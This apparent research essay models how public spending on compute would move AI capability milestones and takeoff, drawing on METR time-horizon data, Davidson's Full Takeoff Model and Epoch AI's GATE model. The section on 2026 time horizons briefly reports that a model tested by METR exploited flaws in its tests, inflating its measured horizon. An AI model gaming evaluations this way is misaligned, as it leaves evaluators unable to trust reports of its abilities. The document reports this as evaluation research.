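From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a constant rate. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that *γ* must have been constant too. *F* is then a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Returns are logarithmic if we measure capability in doublings of the horizon. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

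Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant using two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size and training compute but were trained with nearly the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the models' horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

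Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. This explained 90.6% of the variation in the horizon (R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same body of text, so the larger ones had less text relative to their size. When Whitfill and colleagues instead used the compute that a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, R² rose to 0.949. They estimate *γ* at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long.

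The fit is good over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It also tests only half of the argument, because algorithms are fixed within a family. The data therefore cannot show how much faster algorithms improve when researchers have more compute, and that link still depends on the research equation.

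The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, as reported by The Information. Growth in these projections stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. As a result, AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. More distant milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. Including human researchers changes little. If hiring doesn't slow, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

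On this forecast, a government that kept compute growing at its old rate after 2028 could bring the one-month milestone forward by four years. A tenfold jump under present growth brings it forward by at most 17 months. If compute growth slowed to half its present rate, the same jump would bring it forward by 34 months.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a curve with diminishing returns, which fitted the data slightly better and increased the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Diminishing returns in *F* do not change the time gained from a jump, because ln(*m*)/*g* depends only on the growth of effective compute. They do put the milestone further away, so a lasting change in growth matters more.

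### What happened to time horizons in 2026

The model leaves out research labour, human or AI, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion. In the model, if compute stopped growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would fall towards zero, even with millions of capable AI researchers at work. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast holds only until such an explosion begins. But AI labour could break the link between compute and progress well before then by speeding up research.

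Horizons have grown faster than either of their projections. METR (2026) estimated in January that the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 but only 131 days since 2023. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview already reached about 17 hours in April, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

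In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. A work month is about two doublings longer, so AI would reach it in mid-2027 at the recent pace, or in early 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Both dates are earlier than the no-slowdown projection of 2029, and far earlier than 2033.

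These measurements have large errors. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier set of tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests so often that its estimated horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is known more reliably than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error could more than double or halve the horizons.

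Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, notes that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This difference counts against a strict power law. It may also explain part of the faster growth in 2024, when models passed through much of the easier range, but it cannot explain the growth in 2026, when horizons were already several hours long.

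Work inside AI companies is also harder than the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times the actual horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. A sceptic could reasonably add that year and a half to any forecast for real research, and more if the gap keeps widening, as Naam says it is. This would make the milestone later without changing the formula for how far a jump in spending moves it.

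None of these results shows what happens when compute growth slows, because OpenAI's projections place the slowdown later. But they weaken the premise that horizons grow at a constant rate, which Whitfill and colleagues used to derive the power law. More direct evidence against strict proportionality comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

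The size of that acceleration is far from certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods. When all developers' models are included, the figure is 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration may also be narrow, since Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically.

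### When progress is already accelerating

Faster baseline growth reduces the time that a jump can save. If effective compute grew at twice the assumed rate, a tenfold jump with no response from algorithms would save 4.8 months instead of 9.7. When growth is speeding up, though, the time saved also depends on what is causing the acceleration.

Suppose the next tenfold increase in effective compute would take ten months and the one after that five. Suppose also that takeoff starts after the first increase, in month 10, and ends after the second, in month 15. If a government multiplied effective compute by ten today, takeoff would start immediately.

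If the acceleration comes from outside, for instance because investors have scheduled larger data centres, the next ten months remain slow and takeoff ends in month 10. The jump brings the start forward by ten months but the end by only five, so takeoff lasts five months longer.

If more capable AI causes the acceleration, the faster pace begins as soon as developers have it. They then need only five months for the remaining tenfold increase, so both milestones arrive ten months earlier and takeoff takes just as long. If the government had waited until the original start of takeoff, its tenfold jump would have saved only five months.

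Acceleration depends partly on companies' building plans, which follow the calendar, and partly on AI's contribution to research, which grows with its capability. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, a jump would also bring forward much of the later acceleration. Multiplying compute early would then save considerably more time than multiplying it by the same amount a year later, when developers would need fewer months for each factor of ten.

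## The Full Takeoff Model: spending that accelerates after a wake-up

When AI helps to build better AI, growth rates change, so a modeller has to simulate spending and automation together. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) was the first detailed attempt to do this. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account on the model's website, presents its three core equations, which cover hardware research, software research, and the production of goods and services. Each equation combines human labour, equipment and the effective compute that runs AI. Their output in one step of the simulation determines how much equipment and compute there is in the next, and how many tasks AI can then automate.

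Spending on AI grows slowly until the wake-up and faster afterwards. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson puts the wake-up at the point when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, although a footnote gives 3%. He estimates that automating 1% of tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output, so automating 6% would add roughly $3 trillion. Investment in AI was then tens of billions of dollars a year, and he expected investors and governments to raise it as fast as they could once they saw what AI could produce.

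Judging by spending, the wake-up has already happened. Five American companies plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026. If they divide their budgets as Google does, about $540 billion will go on servers and networking, almost as much as the whole semiconductor industry earned when Davidson wrote. A government that starts a programme now can therefore only affect what happens after the wake-up, which in the model depends on four growth rates.

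### The four spending inputs

Davidson's full study, *Takeoff speeds report*, derives these rates from loosely comparable cases. He calls them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The rates compound continuously, so 22% means a rise of about 25% over a year.

| Input | Growth after the wake-up | Range Davidson finds plausible | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips worldwide | 22% | 10–40% | Time needed to build chip plants |
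| Largest training run's share of chips | 75% | 55–450% | A cap of 10% of the world's yearly computation |
| Hardware research | 17% | 8–35% | Past research outweighs new research for years |
| Software research | 25% | 15–40% | Each doubling of research gives only 1.25 doublings of efficiency |

Davidson set the growth rate for chips by averaging three rough guides. TSMC's revenue had been growing at 14 to 29% a year. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20 to 45% a year, but he marked this down because chips have a much more complicated supply chain. Finally, a chip plant takes two to five years to build, so if each existing plant could help to build one more in that time, capacity would grow at 14 to 35% a year. In the model, this growth continues until the world spends 10% of its output on computation, but AI usually automates all cognitive tasks before then.

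Davidson assumes that after the wake-up, the supply of chips is limited by manufacturing capacity rather than buyers' willingness to pay. He therefore treats spending on chips as a count of chips and ignores price increases. On that assumption, extra government spending increases the world's total number of chips only if it speeds up the building of plants.

Spending on AI chips has since grown faster than his range. The computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, so spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of 52%. Some of this growth comes from chipmakers shifting capacity from phones and personal computers to AI, which they cannot do indefinitely. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by single-digit percentages a year, so 22% may be too high once most advanced production lines are making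 AI chips.

The model also has no separate limit for electricity. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* finds that power is likely to be the first constraint on training runs and chip manufacturing the second. It still concludes that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be possible by 2030.

Software research changes least at the wake-up. Davidson assumes it grows about 20% a year before and 25% after. He also assumes that each doubling of research yields 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so efficiency grows 25% a year before the wake-up and 31% after. He found returns twice as high on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, but halved them because researchers get quicker feedback on an established benchmark than on something nobody has built before. Using the higher figure would have brought full automation forward by about three years.

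Davidson's rate of algorithmic progress is the input most clearly out of date. The estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 125%, four times his figure. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 1.9-fold a year, corresponds to twice his figure.

### Room to enlarge the largest run

Davidson caps the largest training run at 10% of the computation that the world's chips could perform in a year, which could mean 30% of the chips for four months. He took the world total from Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Lohn estimated that separate graphics processors could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and that all processors, including those in phones, could perform about 2 × 10²⁹.

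The largest publicly known run in July 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could therefore scale up the largest run by three to four OOMs before reaching the cap. Davidson expected this margin to shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030, because spending on the largest run would rise about 400-fold and the world's computation only about fivefold.

He gives two inconsistent rates for this growth. One is about threefold a year, and the other is a continuous rate of 72 to 75%, which is about a doubling a year. His totals fit the doubling, and so does the trend since then. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year and the computing power of new chips 2.5-fold, so the largest runs' share has been doubling each year.

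Much of the room for growth has probably been used already. Berg and Ho's national project could train a model about 16 times larger than the trend by the end of 2027, a gain of 1.2 OOMs. It would use about 18% of what the country's chips could do in a year, which may be more than Davidson's cap allows. A reasonable estimate of the remaining room is therefore one OOM, which would last a little over three years if the share keeps doubling.

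### Why hardware research pays off late

In Davidson's model, chips improve as cumulative hardware research grows. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on this research grew at 5.4% a year and GPU performance per dollar grew at 28% a year. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore gave about 5.2 doublings of performance per dollar. If cumulative research grew at 17% a year, performance per dollar would grow at 88% a year and double every nine months.

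Reaching that rate takes more than ten years, because the faster growth applies only to new research. If annual spending has been growing steadily at 5%, the accumulated total equals about 20 years of spending at the current level. If annual spending then starts to grow at 17%, the total's growth rate is only 7% after three years and passes 10% after about eight.

A one-time jump in spending has a much faster effect. Doubling the annual budget immediately raises growth in cumulative spending from 5% to 10%, and growth in performance per dollar from 26% to 52%. If spending then grows at 17%, chips' performance per dollar rises 5.6-fold over three years, compared with 2.5-fold without the jump. Davidson leaves such a jump out of the model and worries that this makes it conservative, since a jump could significantly shorten takeoff.

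Semiconductor research cost about $70 billion a year when he wrote, so doubling it would have taken less than a third of the budget of an Apollo-sized programme. On these figures, the government would get more effective compute by paying for research than by buying chips. But the calculation assumes that twice the money buys twice the research. There are too few experienced chip researchers to absorb the money, and more people working at once get in each other's way. New designs also have to wait for factories to adopt them, so a jump in spending in 2027 would have little effect on takeoff if AI automates its own research within a year or two.

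### How long the gap takes to cross

The length of takeoff depends on how fast effective compute grows and on the size of the effective FLOP gap. Davidson's best guess of four OOMs comes from evidence that points in different directions:

- OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. After trying both models, Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, which makes about five OOMs.
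- In humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Stretching this to a brain ten times larger gives about 120 points, which would be enough to cross the gap. In training compute, this is one or two OOMs.
- Some jobs may require training on tasks that take months to show whether the AI has done well. If 20% of tasks need feedback only within seconds, the gap could exceed five OOMs.
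- Companies may find it hard to hand over part of a job. AI that is useful for 20% of tasks might then need to be almost good enough for all of them, which makes the gap smaller.

He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The comparison with brains is the weakest, as he partly acknowledges, because AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

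Davidson first calculates how long takeoff would last without any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year while that run's share of the world's chips is growing, and by 0.4 OOMs a year afterwards. If the growing share supplies one OOM of a four-OOM gap, the other three take about 7.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year, which he rounds to eight. The full simulation includes further delays and gives about 12 years.

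Letting AI do part of the work cuts this to about five. If AI automates half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which can raise output further, to as much as eight times the original level. The general formula for automating a fraction *x* of tasks is a boost between

1 / (1 − *x*) and 1 / (1 − *x*)³

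At 20% automation, the boost is a factor of 1.25 to 2. It multiplies the effect of spending, so if investment doubles the inputs to hardware research and automation doubles them again, they quadruple. In this respect, automation makes public money more productive during takeoff, at least until AI does nearly all of the work.

Davidson explains with a simple calculation why automation shortens takeoff about 2.5-fold. Let *x* now be the fraction of tasks that AI has yet to automate, and suppose progress is 1/*x* times as fast as it would be without AI. Reducing *x* from 0.8 to zero takes 0.8 units of time at constant speed, but 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, at the rising speed. The ratio is 2.5, and most of the time saved comes near the end.

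At first, human investment still matters more than automation. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, automation's effect on chip quality and software becomes significant compared with the effect of rising investment when AI has automated about 25% of tasks. For spending on computation, the threshold is about 45%. These figures come from a simpler version of the model that leaves out bottlenecks. Including them would raise both thresholds.

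Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. He redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and shortened takeoff to about four years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work shortened takeoff to about three years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 3.6 years and full automation in 2045 instead of 2043, apparently from another version of the simulation.

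The dates depend on spending too. Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, used comparisons with biological brains to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, and when developers could afford it. Davidson kept her compute estimates, adjusted for his more demanding endpoint. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow only 3% a year after reaching about $200 billion, while Davidson assumed it would keep doubling every three years until it reached 1% of world output. He calculates that faster spending growth brings full automation about two years nearer, and that help from less capable AI brings it about six years nearer. Other changes delay it, so in his central scenario the date moves six years overall, from 2050 to 2044.

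### Why spending ranks low among the inputs

Davidson lists the seven inputs that matter most for takeoff speed, and growth in investment is not among them. The first two are the compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap. The next three are the penalty for having more researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. The last two are how much unautomated tasks slow research and how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer.

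The ranking comes from changing one input at a time, from a value that slows takeoff to one that speeds it up. Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". This method works well when inputs are independent, but investment inputs are not, because whatever leads investors or governments to spend more on chips probably also leads them to spend more on research.

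A simplified version of the model shows the difference. As in Davidson's calculation without AI help, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and the largest run's growing share of chips covers one of them. Chips, hardware research and software research cover the other three. The slow and fast cases use the ends of Davidson's plausible ranges.

| Inputs changed | Takeoff in the slow case | Takeoff in the fast case | Difference |
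|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 8.4 years | 6.4 years | 2.0 years |
| Hardware research only | 8.4 years | 6.0 years | 2.4 years |
| Software research only | 8.5 years | 6.3 years | 2.2 years |
| All three | 11.7 years | 4.8 years | 6.9 years |

With all three inputs at their central values, takeoff lasts 7.5 years. No single input changes this by more than a third, but together they can more than halve it or double it. If ranked by individual effect, each would fall below the uncertain gap, where every additional order of magnitude adds 2.5 years. A national mobilisation would probably raise all three inputs at once, so the last row describes it best.

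Davidson's random simulations include a strong correlation between different kinds of investment. He thinks he made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extreme outcomes. But he also keeps every input within his chosen range, which excludes some extreme outcomes. The simulations reflect the total uncertainty better than the ranking does, though they don't show how much of it comes from spending.

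### One buyer takes a year's chips

Spending matters most in Davidson's model if the gap is small. He describes a single buyer that buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and uses the chips to make the biggest training run a hundred times larger. If the gap is two OOMs or less, AI could then go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them in about a year. A small gap combined with plenty of room to enlarge the biggest run accounts for many of the simulations in which takeoff lasts under a year.

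A government is one of the few buyers that could do this, but it has become harder since 2022. The entire AI chip market was worth about $20 billion a year at that time, so buying most of it would have cost a little over $10 billion. Buying half of the Nvidia chips that Berg and Ho projected American companies would purchase would cost $115 billion a year. There is also only about one order of magnitude of room left, so the purchase would allow a training run about ten times larger rather than a hundred times larger.

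Even so, a two-OOM gap could close quickly. At present rates, new chips and better algorithms add about 0.9 OOMs a year without any increase in the largest run's share of chips. If a government also raised that share to its maximum in the same year, effective compute would rise by about 1.9 OOMs. This would require organising all those chips into one run within a year. Davidson finds that conceivable but expects it to take much longer.

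Using up the room before takeoff makes takeoff longer, a result Davidson calls counter-intuitive. In the calculation without AI help, one order of magnitude of room shortens takeoff from ten years to 7.5. If a government used up this room beforehand, takeoff would last the full ten years.

Takeoff lasts longer only because it starts 2.5 years earlier. It ends at the same time as before, because reaching the final milestone takes the same total growth whether that growth comes early or late. With automation, the end would also come earlier, because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work would begin to speed up research sooner.

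Davidson does not recommend a crash programme now to slow takeoff, though this might seem to be an argument for one. When he wrote, he feared that larger runs could set off the wake-up and bring full automation forward by many years, leaving less time for safety research. The risk of setting off the wake-up is no longer a reason to hold back, but losing time for safety research still is.

### Re-running the model with newer data

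Present growth rates alone make Davidson's takeoff much shorter. Training compute is growing fivefold a year and algorithms are improving 3.5-fold, which together add 1.24 OOMs of effective compute a year. At that speed, crossing a four-OOM gap takes 3.2 years even without help from AI, compared with his eight. His model starts at 0.7 OOMs a year, and most of the difference comes from faster algorithmic progress.

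The largest known training run in mid-2025 used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run will use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. If algorithms have improved 3.5-fold a year since 2020, that equals nearly 10³¹ effective FLOP. At these rates, AI would reach Davidson's 10³² threshold for 20% of tasks in late 2027 and his 10³⁶ threshold for all tasks around the start of 2031. If algorithms have improved only 1.9-fold a year, the effective FLOP figure for 2026 is about 40 times smaller and both dates are years later.

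Updating the public version of the model gives a similar range. Its original central scenario has full automation in 2040. Epoch AI's growth estimates from about the start of 2025 have effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and entering them moves the date to late 2034. Assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to about 2 × 10³². That change alone gives 2032, and both together give late 2028. Under more aggressive or more cautious assumptions, the results range from 2026 to the mid-2030s.

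Little of this shift comes from spending. The lower compute requirement accounts for six to eight years of it, depending on which change is applied first, and faster growth accounts for the remaining three to six. Annual growth in training spending rises from about 1.9-fold to 2.5-fold, while annual algorithmic progress rises from about 1.2-fold to threefold. On a logarithmic scale, spending contributes about a fifth of the combined increase, or roughly one year of the shift. Raising the growth of chip spending after the wake-up from 19% to 40% a year shortens takeoff by only about four months.

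However, the updated model needs research inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year to produce threefold algorithmic progress. If spending on researchers and experiments paid for most of that growth, it explains much more of the growth update, but still none of the change in the compute requirement.

The 2.5% figure was a judgement, and it influenced the result more than any growth rate did. Davidson had already shown the effect of such a change in his Open Philanthropy simulations, where lowering the median compute requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to late 2033 and shortened median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

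By late 2026, AI companies had better evidence. The AI Futures Project attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI. If research output has risen by that much, Davidson's formula implies that AI has automated between 16% and 41% of research tasks. Takeoff, as measured by AI research tasks, may therefore have already begun, in which case any new public money would arrive after it started.

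At Davidson's rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold jump in compute would have equalled 2.5 years of growth, about three times as long as at present rates.

### What critics dispute

Critics object to how the model's code spreads tasks by difficulty, which affects the date of the wake-up. The user sets the compute needed to automate all tasks and the gap between that and the compute needed to automate 20% of them. The code derives the lower thresholds from the same gap. If the gap is *G* OOMs, AI reaches 10% automation at 1.21*G* OOMs below the compute needed for full automation, and 5% at 1.36*G* OOMs below it.

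Suppose new evidence raises the estimated requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while 20% automation still needs 10³². The gap between the two grows from four OOMs to seven, so the original code lowers the threshold for 6% automation from about 10³⁰·⁷ to 10²⁹·⁷ FLOP, even though nothing has changed for the easy tasks. The wake-up and the faster spending growth that follows then come about two and a half years earlier. If the lower thresholds are held fixed, the wake-up does not move, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of the roughly 8.6 years in the original code.

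Davidson replies that if tasks above 20% lie close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably do too. He also chose the shape partly for convenience, and expects the true distance from 1 to 20% to be at least about as large as the distance from 20 to 100%. The objection holds for the wake-up date, but it matters less now that spending has risen sharply, because a modeller can enter that date directly.

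A broader criticism is of Davidson's conclusion that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation comes sooner, because weaker AI has more time to help. This follows in the model when a user widens the gap and changes nothing else. In reality, whatever slows takeoff might also make AI less useful for research or discourage investors, which could delay full automation. Critics give the example of a world in which AI automates the easy tasks, runs short of good data for the rest, and loses its funding. The model cannot produce that outcome, since spending never falls after the wake-up.

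Davidson largely agrees on investment. He considers the model's lack of a profit motive a significant weakness, and accepts that AI companies might not capture enough of the value they create to pay for much larger training runs, even after everyone has recognised AI's potential. He defends the research equations more firmly, arguing that extending past trends would underestimate progress if research budgets grow faster than before. He knows of no better way than the equations to estimate by how much.

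Davidson's model uses fixed growth rates for spending and leaves out the profit motive. This matters particularly for state spending, because the model cannot show whether public money adds to private investment or replaces it. In *GATE*, investment depends on the returns that a forward-looking planner expects.

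## GATE: spending chosen by forward-looking investors

The social planner in *GATE* chooses how much of the world's output to put into AI each year by looking decades ahead at what AI will be worth. *GATE* is therefore the only one of the three main models in which private spending could react to a government programme.

### What the planner maximises

The planner maximises the lifetime welfare of a representative household:

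∫ *e*^(−(*β* − *g_L*)*t*) × (*c*(*t*)^(1 − *η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*) d*t*

Here *c* is consumption per person, *g_L* is population growth, and *β* is the rate at which the planner discounts future consumption, 5% a year by default. The parameter *η* determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much once consumption has doubled, so the planner has some reason not to impoverish people now to benefit much richer people later. Epoch AI also assumes by default that investors know for certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

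Each year the planner divides world output among five uses: consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as factories and buildings. The total cannot exceed output, so extra AI spending means less consumption or less ordinary investment. The planner also decides how to split compute between training AI and running it.

### From spending to automation

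Research improves chips and algorithms through two equations of the same form. For chips:

growth rate of *H* = *θ* × *H*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*

*H* is the computation that a dollar of hardware can perform in a year, and *I* is annual spending on hardware research. The constant *θ* fits the equation to the current rate of progress, and *φ* sets how much harder improvements become to find as chips get better. Epoch AI sets *λ* at only 0.14, because researchers duplicate each other's work and because extra money buys less than a proportional increase in research staff. Doubling the budget therefore speeds up progress by about 10%, and multiplying it by ten speeds it up by 38%. In Davidson's equations, doubling the budget doubles the rate at which chips improve, so a crash research programme speeds up progress far more in his model than in this one.

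Progress also slows as chips and algorithms approach their assumed limits, which are 100,000 times the 2025 level for chips and 10,000 times for algorithms. Better algorithms make all existing compute more effective, while better chip designs help only when someone buys the new chips.

Buying chips quickly is expensive. Let *x* be the compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. As a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at normal prices, the planner pays

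((*ax* + 1)^*χ* − 1) / (*χa*)

with *a* = 2 years and *χ* = 4 by default. Adding 10% to the stock costs about 13% of its value, but adding 100% costs ten times its value. If the stock is already adding its own size every year, ten times the spending buys only 2.2 times as much new compute. An Apollo-sized programme, which raises spending by 29%, buys about 10% more.

These costs depend on the size of the existing stock, so they ease as it grows. If a tenfold spending jump is permanent and private investors do not react, solving the equation year by year from the same starting point gives a stock 2.4 times its baseline size after one year, 3.9 times after two and 5.3 times after three. The stock approaches ten times its baseline size only later, so most of the jump's effect on dates would come too late for a takeoff that lasts a year or two.

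The default costs are probably too steep. Epoch AI based the normal price on what an H100 actually cost when the stock of AI chips was already growing very fast, so the equation adds the cost of rapid growth a second time. Supply has also continued to expand quickly. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. More powerful chips account for part of that increase, and a single supplier can grow by taking factory capacity from others, but such fast growth is still hard to reconcile with a tenfold penalty for doubling the stock in a year.

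In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do stays at 10% until effective training compute reaches about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. It then rises with the logarithm of compute, reaching 100% at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, so each order of magnitude in that range automates about another 15% of tasks. Letting AI systems think for longer can make up for as much as 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. The tasks include physical work, unlike those in Davidson's model.

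Automation then raises output:

output = *A* × *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

*K* is ordinary capital, *A* is a constant, and *T* combines the work that people and AI do on all tasks. The tasks complement each other, so those that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the others. For example, if AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and people moved to the other 70%, *T* would rise about 2.5-fold and output 1.8-fold without more capital.

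### Spending first, revenue later

Under these assumptions, investment in compute can exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025. The planner spends this money before AI produces much, diverting it from ordinary capital to chip plants and data centres. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, estimate that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

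They explain this mainly by the value of human work. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of it. Suppose full automation is 20 years away and would be worth $50 trillion a year. At a 5% discount rate, bringing it forward by one year is worth about $19 trillion today. The planner would pay less than that, because the households that benefit will be much richer, but the sum is still large enough to justify spending trillions long before any revenue arrives.

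Fast expansion is very expensive, so this money buys less compute than the dollar figure suggests. If the stock of compute is already doubling each year, 50 times the spending buys only about 3.5 times as much new compute in the first year.

Economic growth speeds up well before automation is complete. In Potlogea and Ho's default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50 and 70%. Even with modest returns to research, the world accumulates enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. Growth accelerates over roughly one decade.

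The default dates are less credible than this general pattern. In the simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. But the compute requirement for automation may be far too high. Automation would come much sooner with the requirement of about 10³² effective FLOP in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the update of Davidson's model.

### What lowers the investment

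Potlogea and Ho tested whether more realistic investors would spend less. They first added a "research wedge", which represents the benefits of research that go to competitors and the public instead of the company that paid for it. A wedge of 10 barely changed investment in 2025.

The wedge divides research spending by ten inside the growth equation, but this lowers the planner's estimate of progress by only 28%, because progress depends on spending to the power of 0.14. The wedge also leaves the return on chips unchanged. The test is therefore too mild to show that uncaptured benefits hardly matter in reality.

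Investors' doubt about automation has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho kept the research wedge and gave investors a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. Investment then fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. Once AI automates more than 30% of tasks, these investors rule out the pessimistic case and invest as if full automation were certain.

A third change prevents workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over their own. With all three changes, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% around full automation.

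Epoch AI considers values of *χ* from 3 to 5 plausible. If the stock of compute was already doubling each year, the equation implies that a tenfold rise in spending buys 2.7 times as much new compute in the first year when *χ* is 3, and 1.9 times as much when *χ* is 5. Across this range, new compute therefore rises much less than spending.

Epoch AI judges, from experience with the model rather than a systematic ranking, that the most influential inputs are the compute needed for full automation, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to research. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* says the model has more than forty parameters and calls the method for solving it "clunky". The standard version runs in one-year steps, which are too coarse to detect the one or two months that an Apollo-sized programme might save.

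### Why real investors spend so much less

The five largest American spenders may invest $828 billion in 2026, which is about 3% of the planner's $25 trillion and 0.7% of world output. That is roughly four times the $200 billion a year that Epoch AI used as the model's starting point, or about a third of the way to a 50-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. Investment has risen, as the model implies, but the model's level of investment is still about 30 times too high.

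Potlogea and Ho think the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors with their own money at stake may know something the model leaves out. They also suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, may not know what it will cost to automate physical work, or may be following convention. They cannot say which of these reasons matters most.

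That conclusion depends on treating the planner's choice as the right benchmark. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, points out that companies in a winner-take-all market may invest too much in the short run, because each wants a stronger claim on future monopoly profits. They also do not pay for the dangers that AI creates for everyone else, so it is not obvious that society gets too little AI research. Epoch AI acknowledges in its technical paper that a single planner cannot represent this kind of competition.

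The objections weaken the case for using the model's investment figures as a forecast or a target for public spending, but they do not affect its general point that investors who expect large returns will spend before revenue arrives and adjust their spending when those expected returns change.

### When public money replaces private money

Golub notes that if markets are sufficiently complete, they would produce the planner's solution, apart from the spillovers of research. This implies that if investors already choose the amount of spending they consider best, public purchases of the same thing mostly replace private ones, though neither Golub nor Epoch AI spells this out.

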